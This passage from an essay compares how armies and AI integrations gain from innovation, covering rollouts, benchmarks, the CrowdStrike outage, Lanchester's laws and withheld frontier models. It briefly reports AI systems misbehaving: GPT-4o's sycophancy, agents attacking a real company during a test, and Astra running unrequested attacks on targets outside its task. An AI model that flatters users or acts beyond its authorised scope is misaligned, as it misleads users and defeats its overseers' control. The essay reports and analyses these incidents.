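A trial could measure how much of the preparation an agent can take over. Researchers would give the same integration to many similar offices and randomly assign each office to one of two arrangements. In one, people would train the staff, tidy the records and redesign the approvals. In the other, the agent would do all this within limits the office sets. The researchers would count the work finished correctly each month, the hours people spent on preparation, and the errors found a year later.

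They would repeat the trial with new offices for several generations of models. If agents are learning to do the adapting, the advantage of human preparation should shrink with each generation. Giving some offices each new model a few months later than others would also help separate the effects of better models from those of growing experience, which is why he and his colleagues call for staggered introductions.

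### Adoption lags, spread and sharpness

The company's results give a rough idea of how learning affects sharpness. In the preferred estimate, developers gained 12% on adoption and 46% by April 2026, so about a quarter of the gain came immediately. Suppose 100 equal adopters start together and follow this pattern, with the remaining three quarters of the gain arriving evenly over the next nine months. Sharpness, measured monthly, would be 25%, compared with 100% if they had nothing to learn, and half the effect would take three months to arrive.

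If two adopters start each month, sharpness stays at about 2%, and learning only delays the halfway point from 25 months to nearly 29. Learning therefore affects sharpness most when everyone adopts at once. Unlike an army that trains before it attacks, most firms learn while they use the integration, and their gains arrive as they learn.

Slow steps can have the opposite effect if many adopters share the same one. In the invoice example, faster checking alone gave a gain of about 3.6 times. If approval later becomes ten times faster too, the total time falls to one minute and the gain reaches ten times. If most firms are waiting for a rule on who is liable for automated payments, they could all speed up approval within weeks of a government settling it. If each firm is instead held up by something different, such as old records in one and a reluctant manager in another, the same improvements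 will come at different times.

The first adopters to benefit will probably be those with new systems and little to reorganise, which fits Horowitz's idea of organisational capital. But the benefits may not stay concentrated in a few places for long. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that the country's lead over others is modest and shrinking. Coding tools can therefore spread across borders fairly quickly, even while two departments of the same company get very different results from them.

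## Learning from battle and learning from use

A company that installs an invoice checker can tell within weeks whether it saves time, because its clerks use it every day. An army that has trained for a new way of fighting may wait decades for a comparable test in battle. Even if armies and software improve at the same rate, an army can change more between tests because its tests are further apart.

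### Why rare tests produce surprises

Take two armies that start out equally effective, one of which then improves relative to the other by 3% a month. If they could fight a small, harmless trial battle every month, each trial would show a step of 3%, and nobody would be surprised. If they first meet after 60 months, the better army turns out to be about 5.9 times as effective as its opponent, which looks like a sudden leap. More generally, if the ratio between them grows by a share *g* each month and *n* months pass between tests, then

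*ratio at this test ÷ ratio at the last test = (1 + g)^n*

If armies improve by 3% a month, yearly tests would show jumps of about 43%. The armies improve at the same rate however often anyone tests them, so only the observers' knowledge changes in jumps.

AI Impacts' method would not count the rise to 5.9 as a discontinuity if observers knew the true trend, because five years of growth at 3% a month should produce that rise. In peacetime, however, they may have only an old trend. If the ratio was growing by 1% a month when they last measured it, a rise to 5.9 equals nearly 15 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of almost ten years, even though the ratio never grew faster than 3% a month.

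People can usually benefit from an improvement without knowing about it. A company that first measured its invoice checker after five years might be surprised by how much the tool had improved, but its clerks would have benefited from each improvement as it arrived.

In war, the attack that reveals an advantage can also produce its effect. Suppose the better army needs a ratio of three to break its opponent's defences and reaches it in the 38th month. If neither side knows this and neither attacks, the advantage changes nothing. When the better army attacks in the 60th month, its opponent may lose its army, territory and government within weeks. Almost the whole effect arrives in those weeks, so it really is sharp, however gradual the improvement behind it was. The loser may never get another chance to use what it has learned.

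Software can also work this way when people aren't allowed to use it until it passes a test. If a company lets its invoice checker approve payments only after it passes an annual trial, a year of improvements can take effect on the day it passes.

### What a battle can teach

The great powers of Europe fought no large-scale war with one another between 1871 and 1914. Krepinevich argues in The National Interest that this is partly why so many generals failed to see how machine guns and better artillery had changed warfare. In 1914, their armies tested more than forty years of changes at once.

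Battles are also hard to learn from. At Cambrai in 1917, the British advanced about five miles on the first day, according to Imperial War Museums' *How the Battle of Cambrai Changed Fighting Tactics on the Western Front*. The advance showed that tanks, infantry, aircraft and new artillery methods could together get through an elaborate trench system. But by that evening about half of the 378 fighting tanks were out of action, slightly more of them from breakdowns than from enemy fire. The Germans began a counter-offensive ten days after the attack, and by early December the British had given up most of the ground they had won.

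Krepinevich says the British had made no plans to exploit such a rapid breakthrough, but other accounts describe one. Prescott (2018) writes in *Failing to Exploit Success* that the operation began as a plan for a limited raid. General Julian Byng, who commanded the attacking army, expanded it into a plan for a full breakthrough, after which his Cavalry Corps was to ride through the gap and seize key points around Cambrai. The Western Front Association's *The Battle of Cambrai* likewise describes Byng as seeing a great opportunity for the cavalry. Prescott criticizes the plan as too complicated, with poor timing and too few resources for the pursuit, and says headquarters could not control their units once they had left the trenches.

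Prescott, a US Army major, wrote this as a staff-college monograph and judged Byng by modern American doctrine, with hindsight. His explanation is still plausible. After years of trench warfare, British commanders had little practice in moving large formations across open country, and they could hardly get any until an attack broke through. If only one attack in ten breaks through, an army has to make about ten attacks to test its pursuit once. Early failures can hide later faults in software agents in the same way. If an agent usually fails to read a supplier's bill, its developers will seldom find out how badly it handles the payment.

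An army may draw the wrong lesson even from a complete victory. Gray (2006), in *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare*, argues that only the "audit of war" can reveal a revolutionary change in fighting, and that even war does not do so reliably. The historians Williamson Murray and MacGregor Knox had written that such a change becomes clear only in a war against a significantly backward opponent. Gray, a strategist, replies that almost any moderately competent army can beat such an opponent, so the victory is poor evidence for the new method. He thinks the German victories of 1939 to 1941 depended heavily on enemies who were badly prepared. An army that achieves a ratio of 5.9 against one opponent may therefore achieve a much smaller ratio against another.

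Even frequent fighting does not show how an army's systems would perform in another kind of war. After 2001, American forces fought insurgents and terrorists almost constantly, while most of their large procurement programmes prepared them for war with a major power. Haelig, in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, argues that these small wars could not test the new systems properly. Drones and information networks worked well against insurgents, but a major power might greatly reduce their advantage at the start of a war. In 2006 the Army set up a system for collecting lessons from the field. Haelig thinks it worked fairly well for the wars the Army was fighting, but warns against applying those lessons to a different kind of war.

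Armies can also learn by watching other countries' wars, but this helps little if they don't believe the lessons apply to them. Germany conquered Poland in the autumn of 1939, about eight months before it attacked France. The campaign alerted the world to the potential of blitzkrieg, yet, as Krepinevich notes, the French army hardly changed.

The French had some excuse for not adapting after Poland's defeat. As Gray's argument about weak opponents suggests, that defeat did not prove that the same methods would work against a stronger army behind better defences. Eight months was also very little time to change an army. Krepinevich gives Poland only one sentence, too little to show whether the French refused to learn or ran out of time.

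Navies, however, did not need a war to accept steel and turbines. France launched a fast steam-powered ship of the line in 1851, and Britain responded quickly. A likely reason is that much of the improvement was easy to measure in peacetime. A navy can time a ship over a fixed distance, or fire a gun at a piece of armour and inspect the hole.

It is harder to measure how a new ship will change a war. Navies accepted the other change without a war, but according to Krepinevich, the major naval powers tended to discount submarine campaigns against shipping even after Germany had waged one in the First World War. Peacetime trials can show a lot about single pieces of equipment, but much less about how a whole force will fare against an enemy trying to defeat it, which is where doctrine matters most.

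### Exercises and war games

Exercises use real units. In a war game, people play the commanders, and rules or umpires decide what happens to their forces. Exercises and war games are the closest thing an army has to a developer's routine tests, because it can repeat them as often as it can afford to.

An exercise can show how long an order takes to reach a company, whether two columns block each other on a road, and how many vehicles break down in a day's march. An exercise could have exposed several of the weaknesses at Cambrai, including unreliable wireless sets and the difficulty of getting cavalry through a narrow gap on time. But nobody is trying to kill the crews, so it reveals little about how they will behave under fire. Somebody also has to decide which tanks the mock enemy has destroyed, using beliefs about the weapons that can be tested only in combat.

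An exercise also measures only one side. If an army improved by 1% a month, its exercises would show it getting 82% better over five years. But if its likely enemy improved by 4% a month, the army would have fallen behind by a factor of 5.8. To detect this, it would need to know as much about the enemy's progress as about its own.

War games help with part of this, because the opposing player can try moves that the planners did not expect. They also cost little enough that planners can try a dozen plans. But their results depend on the rules: if the rules make a forest impassable to tanks, no player will send tanks through it, however many games they play. In 1940 the Allies failed to anticipate a tank attack through the forest of the Ardennes. A good game can lead people to notice an assumption like that and argue about it, but it can't show who is right.

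Peacetime preparation can leave much of an army unsure about its own methods. According to The National Interest, much of the German army doubted that blitzkrieg could bring great advantages until it fought the Second World War.

### How developers learn from use

Developers can observe actual work, and those running the invoice checker start by logging it. For each invoice, the scaffold records the software version, the tools the model used, its answer, and whether a clerk later corrected that answer. Without the version number, they could not tell whether a change in the error rate came from their new instructions or from a batch of unusual bills.

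They then compare versions on live users, a method known as an A/B test. The software assigns each customer at random to the old version or the new one, and the developers compare the results from the same days. Random assignment matters because customers who volunteer for a new version may differ from those who don't. A common rule of thumb for the number of tasks they need is

*tasks for each version ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²*

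where *p* is the error rate and *d* is the smallest difference they want to detect. This gives them about an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of that size. If the old version makes errors on 10% of invoices and they want to detect a fall to 9%, they need about 14,400 invoices for each version. A provider that runs four million tasks a day can collect that many in about nine hours by giving the new version to 1% of its users, provided somebody finds the errors that quickly. An army that fights one campaign in a generation has no hope of measuring a one-point improvement in its doctrine.

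If the results are good, the developers widen the release in stages. They might give the new version to 1% of users on the first day, 10% on the second, 50% on the third and everyone on the fourth. Before each expansion, they check for errors, crashes and complaints. If the new version fails at every task and they catch the fault on the first day, 40,000 tasks fail instead of four million.

A staged rollout limits damage more than it smooths the gain. In this schedule, half of the users get the new version on the fourth day, so sharpness is 50% when counted by day but still 100% when counted by month. To spread the gain over months, developers would have to hold back a version that already works, which would cost them money and annoy their customers.

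Finally, they keep the old version so that they can withdraw the new one. Withdrawal is usually quick, because the provider only has to send new requests to the old version. Withdrawal does not recover money the faulty version has already paid out.

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how fast learning from use can be and what it can miss. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

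OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, its staff could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI had help from its users, whose widespread public complaints preceded the withdrawal, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported.

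The update had done well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, and later called that decision wrong.

More users in the A/B test might not have helped, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Asking users whether they liked the new model was therefore a poor way to detect sycophancy. The update also included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself,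 but that combining them may have caused the problem. Combinations can produce unexpected faults as well as unexpected gains like those that made the panzer division famous.

OpenAI corrected this fault quickly because it was obvious to many people within days. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update, so a milder form of the problem might have lasted much longer without prompting a withdrawal. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and block a launch based on testers' judgement, even when the A/B results look good.

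### What the records leave out

Developers can learn only from what they record. If the invoice checker pays a false bill and no clerk notices, the log shows a success. An auditor may find the loss a year later, after the developers have released several newer versions. Some customers will also forbid the developers to keep their records, so the developers may not learn of faults that appear only in those customers' offices.

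Rare failures are hard to find even with complete records. If a fault affects one invoice in 100,000, there is a 67% chance that it never appears in a first stage of 40,000 invoices. After full release, at four million invoices a day, it would appear about 40 times a day. Staging still helps, because a later stage will probably expose the fault before everyone has the new version. It helps much less if the fault depends on a condition that never arises during the rollout, such as the end of the tax year.

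The test itself can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software repairs on which Zhang and colleagues compared scaffolds, became a standard measure of AI programming after OpenAI published it in August 2024. Three experts had reviewed each candidate problem before OpenAI chose the final 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

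In most of the flawed problems, the automatic tests rejected correct work. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. One imported a function by a particular name, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features the problem didn't ask for. In one case, the tests covered all three faults fixed in the original repair, but the description given to the model covered only one.

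The 59.4% applies only to the problems in the audit, which OpenAI selected because a model had trouble with them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. If nobody could solve those 82 without luck or inside knowledge, the highest score possible without either would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so progress may have seemed to slow partly because few solvable problems were left.

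OpenAI found a second flaw, which raised scores instead of lowering them. The problems came from public software projects, and the models' training data included some of them. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem text for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a feature that was described in the project's release notes but not in the task. The scores are hard to correct because nobody knows how much each flaw changed them. Comparisons between scaffolds are probably less affected than the scores themselves, because an impossible problem holds every scaffold back equally.

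The outside evaluator Epoch AI also marks the benchmark as "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended replacing it with the newer SWE-Bench Pro, but Dan and colleagues found that most of that benchmark's tasks were flawed too.

Developers had run SWE-bench Verified on one model after another for eighteen months before OpenAI published this audit. Frequent testing prevents the surprise that comes from not looking, as in the example of the two armies, but it does not remove a bias that every test shares. People may even trust a biased measure more because they see it often. A standard benchmark can mislead a developer in this way, much as a long series of small wars can mislead an army.

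### When every copy fails together

Instant copying lets developers correct a fault everywhere in an hour, but it also lets them spread one. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a file that made Windows crash. The file was one of its frequent updates to the rules its software uses to detect attacks on computers. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, Microsoft estimated that this affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines.

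CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the fault got through. In February, the company introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the program on each computer supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In every test, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts any value, so the program never tried to read the missing one. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out the first rule with something other than a wildcard in the 21st field. The program tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

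Real use had not exposed the fault either. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released four earlier rules of the same type in March and April, and all of them worked. Each success increased the company's confidence in a part of the system it had never tried. Like the small wars in Haelig's argument, these releases were frequent and real but did not test what later mattered.

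CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of those that had were restarting repeatedly, so sending out a corrected file was not enough to repair them. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online. The speed of a withdrawal is therefore a poor guide to the speed of recovery when a fault disables the machine that needs the repair.

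CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages, starting with its own computers and then early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike applied neither protection to the rule files, because it designed them for quick responses to new threats. If it had sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since introduced stages for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them. Some computers now wait longer for protection against a new attack, so a developer facing an active attacker has a reason to skip stages.

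The faulty file contained detection rules rather than an AI model, but an AI integration with millions of identical copies has the same weakness. If 1,000 offices each use their own software, with a 1% chance of failure on any day, about ten have a failure each day, and it is practically impossible for all of them to have one on the same day. If all 1,000 use copies of one program that fails everywhere on 1% of days, the average is still ten failures a day, but all the offices are hit together on one day in a hundred.

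Army units can also fail together, because units that share a doctrine share its mistakes. But their crews and equipment vary more than copies of a program do, and a bad order spreads more slowly than a bad software update. A provider could imitate some of that variety by keeping some customers on an older version, though those customers would get improvements later.

Testing carries risks of its own, and in July 2026 AI agents undergoing a test attacked a real company.

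### Telling a revealed jump from a real one

Another advantage of software over armies is that developers can retest old versions, whereas a general cannot bring back the army of five years ago to fight this year's. If a developer has kept all 60 monthly versions of its invoice checker, it can write a new test today and run every version on it. If each version does about 3% better than the one before, the improvement was gradual, even though people noticed it suddenly. If most of the gain appears between two consecutive versions, the improvement was sudden, and the developer can look at what changed that month.

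Besides the scaffold, the developer would need the old models, which providers sometimes retire, and working copies of the tools those versions used. The new test would need tasks that were not in any of the models' training data. Even then, the developer would learn only how the software's ability had changed. Nobody can recreate what the old versions did for the people who used them, because the clerks have since changed their habits and their employers have reorganised around them.

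## Opponents, imitators and withheld models

An army faces an opponent who is trying to destroy it, unlike the clerks who use an invoice checker. A soldier who falls early in a battle does no more shooting, so the losing side becomes steadily worse at inflicting losses, and a modest advantage for one side can end in total defeat for the other.

### How a battle magnifies a small advantage

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described this process in 1916 with a pair of equations. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of soldiers still fighting on each side, and let *a* and *b* be their effectiveness, meaning how many enemies each soldier puts out of action in a day. If all the soldiers can aim at the enemy, then

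*daily losses of A = b × B*, and *daily losses of B = a × A*

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other, which removes time, and integrates. The result is a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

*a × A² − b × B² = constant*

Because the constant cannot change sign, the side that starts with more fighting strength wins if both fight to the end. The rule is known as Lanchester's square law because a side's fighting strength here is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers.

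If two forces of 1,000 soldiers fight and *A* is 20% more effective than *B*, then *a* is 1.2 when *b* is 1, and the constant is 200,000. When *B* has nobody left, 1.2 × *A*² must equal 200,000, so *A* still has about 408 soldiers. Most of *A*'s losses come early. *A* loses 388 soldiers defeating the first 500 enemies, 145 defeating the next 250, and 59 defeating the last 250. *A*'s fighting strength is 1.2 times *B*'s at the start, 1.8 times when *B* is down to 500 soldiers, and 4.2 times when *B* is down to 250.

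The law also shows how much armies can gain from the way they fight. In an example of MacKay's, a force of 1,000 loses to one of 2,000, even though its soldiers are three times as effective. If it can fight the enemy's two halves one after the other, it wins both fights with the same weapons, and has about 816 soldiers left after the first and 577 after the second. The German army did something similar in 1940 when it broke through at Sedan while strong French forces were fighting in Belgium, and the French had no strategic reserve to send against it.

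### How well the law fits real battles

The square law's best result comes from the 36-day battle of Iwo Jima between American and Japanese forces in 1945. In *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, Stymfal (2022) repeated a 1954 test using daily American troop numbers. The original fit had an R² of 0.994, where 1 is perfect. It implied that each Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as each American, and that the Americans won because they had more soldiers.

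Other formulas also fitted well. Stymfal tried a linear law, in which a side's losses depend on both sides' numbers, as when artillery fires blindly into an area and hits more people if more are there. It scored 0.90. He also tried a logarithmic law, in which losses depend on the side's own numbers and the enemy's effectiveness, but not on the enemy's numbers. It scored 0.94, and many formulas close to the square law scored above 0.99. Troop numbers fall fairly smoothly during a long battle, so a good fit to them is weak evidence for any one law. Stymfal also had to estimate the daily Japanese numbers from the model.

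Researchers have daily figures for both sides in the 1943 tank battle at Kursk and the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the three Lanchester laws fitted either battle particularly well or consistently did better than the others. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, report that all three had an R² of only about 0.1 for Kursk in that study. A related study counted only the troops who fought each day, and the square law came last, with an R² of 0.29 against 0.62 for the linear law.

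Splitting Kursk into four phases, such as attacks on prepared defences and the later withdrawal, raised all three scores to about 0.8. Assuming average losses in each phase did equally well, so the kind of fighting mattered more than changes in the size of the forces. Lanchester's equations also assume that twice as many soldiers do twice as much shooting, but Pincombe and colleagues found that the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to how many German soldiers were in the battle.

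Other tests point the same way. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on the institute's own historical data, eight of them by independent outsiders, and none established the square law. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, studied the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War and found that the data did not fit a single, constant level of effectiveness. MacKay thinks such results are to be expected, because the conditions the law assumes, constant slaughter without tactics, rarely allow accurate records, while the battles with good records tend to consist of many small engagements.

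The choice of law makes little difference to the example of the two forces until late in the battle:

| Law | Left in the better force when the other has lost half | Left in the better force at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 612 | 408 |
| Linear | 583 | 167 |
| Logarithmic | 561 | Both forces shrink, but neither reaches zero |

Real armies usually retreat or surrender long before they are wiped out. *Combat Models and Historical Data*, which examines battles of the American Civil War, models the chance of winning using the share of its force that each side can lose and still fight. If each force in the example breaks after losing 30% of its soldiers, *A* has lost about 24% under the square law and 26% under the logarithmic law when *B* breaks, so *A* wins either way and can pursue an enemy that has stopped resisting. A modest advantage can therefore produce a total victory even without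 the square law, but luck still matters, because a margin of four to six percentage points is small enough for one bad decision to reverse it.

### Using software without an opponent

If a company's old integration completes 1,000 tasks a month and its new one completes 1,200, the company's output rises by at most about 20%, and by less if another step, such as a manager's approval, holds up the work. A competitor with the old integration still completes 1,000 tasks every month. After a year the totals are 14,400 and 12,000, so the advantage is still 20%. In the battle, the same 20% advantage left one side with 408 soldiers and the other with none.

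AI used in cyber conflict does have an opponent. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, the military analyst Paul Scharre said he expects AI adoption to be fastest there because logistics do not hold it back.

### Markets in which a small lead wins most customers

Companies that sell integrations also have opponents. Suppose two of them sell invoice checkers at the same price, each customer needs only one, and the better product completes *q* times as many tasks as the other. A simple model of how customers choose is

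*share of customers who buy the better product = q^k ÷ (q^k + 1)*

where *k* measures how strongly customers respond to a difference in quality. With a 20% lead, *q* is 1.2. If *k* is 1, the better product gets about 55% of the customers. If *k* is 10, it gets 86%, and as *k* rises further its share approaches 100%.

A high *k* is plausible where customers can easily compare products and switch between them, and where the winner can serve everyone. Serving everyone is easier with software than with factory goods, provided the seller has enough chips. Automated share trading is an extreme case, because a program that reacts a millisecond sooner can take the whole trade.

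A seller's early success can also help it stay ahead. More customers bring more revenue to pay for better models, and developers learn from customers' corrections where the product fails. In The National Interest, Krepinevich describes a similar "snowball effect" in the fifteenth century, when siege guns were expensive. He writes that richer states used the guns to subdue weaker neighbours and so gained still more resources to exploit their advantage.

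But customers who switch to the better invoice checker complete only 20% more tasks, even if the seller's share of the market doubles in a month. A jump in one company's sales can come mostly from customers changing sellers, so it is not good evidence of a jump in what AI can do.

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have applied Lanchester's equations to market competition as well as to war. The comparison has limits, because a company can win back lost customers by cutting its price or copying the better product, while an army cannot bring back its dead. A dominant company can also lose its market when the technology changes. *A Strategist's Guide to Disruptive Innovation* (Wirtz, 2023) gives the example of Kodak, where an engineer invented the first digital camera in 1975 and executives accurately estimated how long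 digital photography would take to catch on. But the executives thought of Kodak as a chemical company and left the new business to others.

### How long an advantage lasts

A small lead is worth more if rivals are slow to catch up. According to Krepinevich, military advantages have come to last for less time. France did not exploit the fourteenth-century change from cavalry to infantry until late in the fifteenth century. After Napoleon reorganised the French army, other European armies needed at least a decade to compete with it effectively. Britain launched *Dreadnought*, the first battleship to carry only big guns, in 1906, and by 1910 German shipbuilding could offset part of the British lead.

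Imitators of AI models have usually been faster than imitators of armies. The easiest to track are the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI, the best open models of early 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability.

| Advantage | Time others needed |
|---|---|
| Napoleon's army | At least ten years |
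| *Dreadnought* | About four years for Germany to offset part of the lead |
| German armoured warfare | A few years for Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union |
| GPT-4 | More than a year for an open model |
| Leading closed models in early 2026 | Four months for open models, on average |

The figure for GPT-4 comes from *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, which uses a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. According to the same analysis, the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came out four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

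The rows measure different things, since an army catches up when it can fight as well as its rival, while an AI model catches up when it reaches the same score. The four-month figure is also only an average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about three months in October 2025, but at six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* argues that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show. Doubling Epoch AI's average would give about eight months, still much shorter than any of the military lags.

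Whether a lead is decisive depends on how long it lasts compared with the contest. The Allies and the Soviet Union matched German armoured warfare within a few years, but France fell in six weeks. A four-month lead would give an AI developer a decisive advantage only if something happened in that time that its rivals could not undo. This seldom happens in ordinary office work. For example, a company that gets a good invoice checker four months late has lost some money, but it can start saving the next day.

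Opponents can also find a defence without copying anything. Gray argues that a revolutionary change in warfare always sets off a search for antidotes, and that the antidotes eventually succeed. People who send false bills will likewise try new tricks until one gets past an invoice checker. The checker may therefore catch many frauds in its first month and fewer later, even though the software is as good as before.

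A leader can destroy some of its own advantage by introducing something better. Wirtz notes that Britain's *Dreadnought* made every existing battleship obsolete, including those in Britain's own large fleet. Similarly, a developer that releases a much better model can make its own elaborate scaffold unnecessary, while a competitor that never built one loses nothing.

### What rivals can copy

In Krepinevich's revolutions, rivals found new weapons easier to copy than new methods. A scaffold's methods are easy to copy too, because they are code and written instructions, often short. Developers sometimes publish them, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even without the code, a rival can buy the product, watch which steps it takes, and write something similar. It can then test its copy in an afternoon, while an army that copies a doctrine has to train its units first. A good scaffold is therefore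 unlikely to give one company an advantage for long. Quick copying also speeds up the overall effect of better scaffolds, because every company's customers soon get something similar.

Private data slows imitators more than the code does. A developer with thousands of customers has records of which invoices its checker got wrong and what the clerks changed. A rival can copy the instructions based on those records, but it can't use the records themselves to find the next improvement. It also can't connect its copy to a customer's order book until that customer agrees.

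Imitators also need access to a suitable model. A scaffold built for one model may not suit another, so a rival without the original model may have to rebuild much of the scaffold. Developers can narrow the gap by distillation, training their own model on a better one's answers, but this requires access to the better model. The shortage of chips further delays rivals that have the software but cannot run it at scale.

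These obstacles protect the whole integration better than they protect the idea behind it. Rivals might match a new way of checking invoices within weeks if it depends only on clear instructions, but the lead could last much longer if the method depends on five years of corrections and a model that nobody else is allowed to use.

### Advantages that outsiders cannot see

Rivals can copy an innovation only once they know it exists. Britain could not hide *Dreadnought*, so Germany could start to respond as soon as the ship appeared. Small changes are easier to hide. Wirtz writes that before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Japan fitted wooden fins to its aerial torpedoes so that they would work in the harbour's shallow water, and the United States Navy did not anticipate this. This change to an existing weapon was about as modest as a new scaffold for an existing model.

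Scharre thinks software will make military advantages harder to judge. Governments can count each other's aircraft and ships, but they can't tell whose algorithms are better without fighting. Two governments could then each believe they are stronger, which he thinks might make wars more likely.

A laboratory that finishes a stronger model and keeps it private has a hidden advantage of this kind. If it uses the model for six months before release, and rivals need four months after release to match it, then its lead has lasted ten months:

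*total lead = months withheld + months rivals need after release*

Rivals may be developing something similar on their own, which would shorten the lead. Epoch AI's four-month figure is based on models that outsiders can test, so it leaves out any time that closed models spent in private use and any time that developers of open models kept theirs private.

If the laboratory uses the model for AI research during those months, as Aschenbrenner expects, its advantage grows before anyone outside can measure it. The public then sees all the accumulated progress at once, much as infrequent battles reveal years of change in armies. If nobody uses the model, the benefits arrive late and the laboratory gains little except time for more safety tests. In both cases, outsiders see a sudden jump on release day.

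In 2026 developers restricted several of their strongest models. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, and by June it had published a system card, a report on abilities and risks, for two further models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI mainly restricted what GPT-6 Astra will do. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company's announcement, says the rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and would extend to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

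By autumn, many people could use Astra for office work, but very few had access to all its capabilities. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Staged access and outside tests

When the same ability helps both attackers and defenders, giving a powerful model to selected users first lets companies that maintain widely used software find and repair faults before attackers get a similar tool. Epoch AI's estimate for cyber abilities suggests that these companies would have about six or seven months before an open model caught up.

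The head start that early access gives defenders may not be long enough, because a repair protects people only after they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the fault was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders with early access therefore need to shorten the delay between publishing a repair and delivering it, or they waste part of their head start.

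Staged access also gives the chosen users a temporary advantage. If they compete with companies that lack access, the developer is in effect deciding who gets ahead, and the benefits are spread less widely than they would be after a general release. Even while a developer stages access carefully, its own researchers may be using a still stronger model that nobody outside has seen.

Outside tests address that problem better, if the testers get the model before release. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. It estimated that the model could complete half of tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. But METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. METR could therefore show that the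 model was very capable, but not how large its lead was.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary users could not have learned this from the public version, so the test gave outsiders information about what the safeguards were holding back. However, the institute didn't report the result until 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began.

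Outside tests make a withheld model less of a surprise, but its developer keeps the advantage because competitors who read the results still can't use the model. Staged access spreads some of the advantage while leaving the public unsure of its size. A developer that wanted to prevent sudden jumps would need to do both, and to publish the date its staff first used each model and the model's test scores on that date. Outsiders could then work out how long each lead had lasted, and whether a jump on release day had also been sudden inside the laboratory.

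## Armies that field software

Armed forces also deploy software, which changes some of the differences between armies and AI integrations but not others. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, provides cheaply copied software to a vast military organisation but faces no enemy in battle. Ukraine's drone units also use cheap software, but their enemy adapts within weeks or months. The F-35 fighter depends on software that is useless without the expensive aircraft.

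### GenAI.mil

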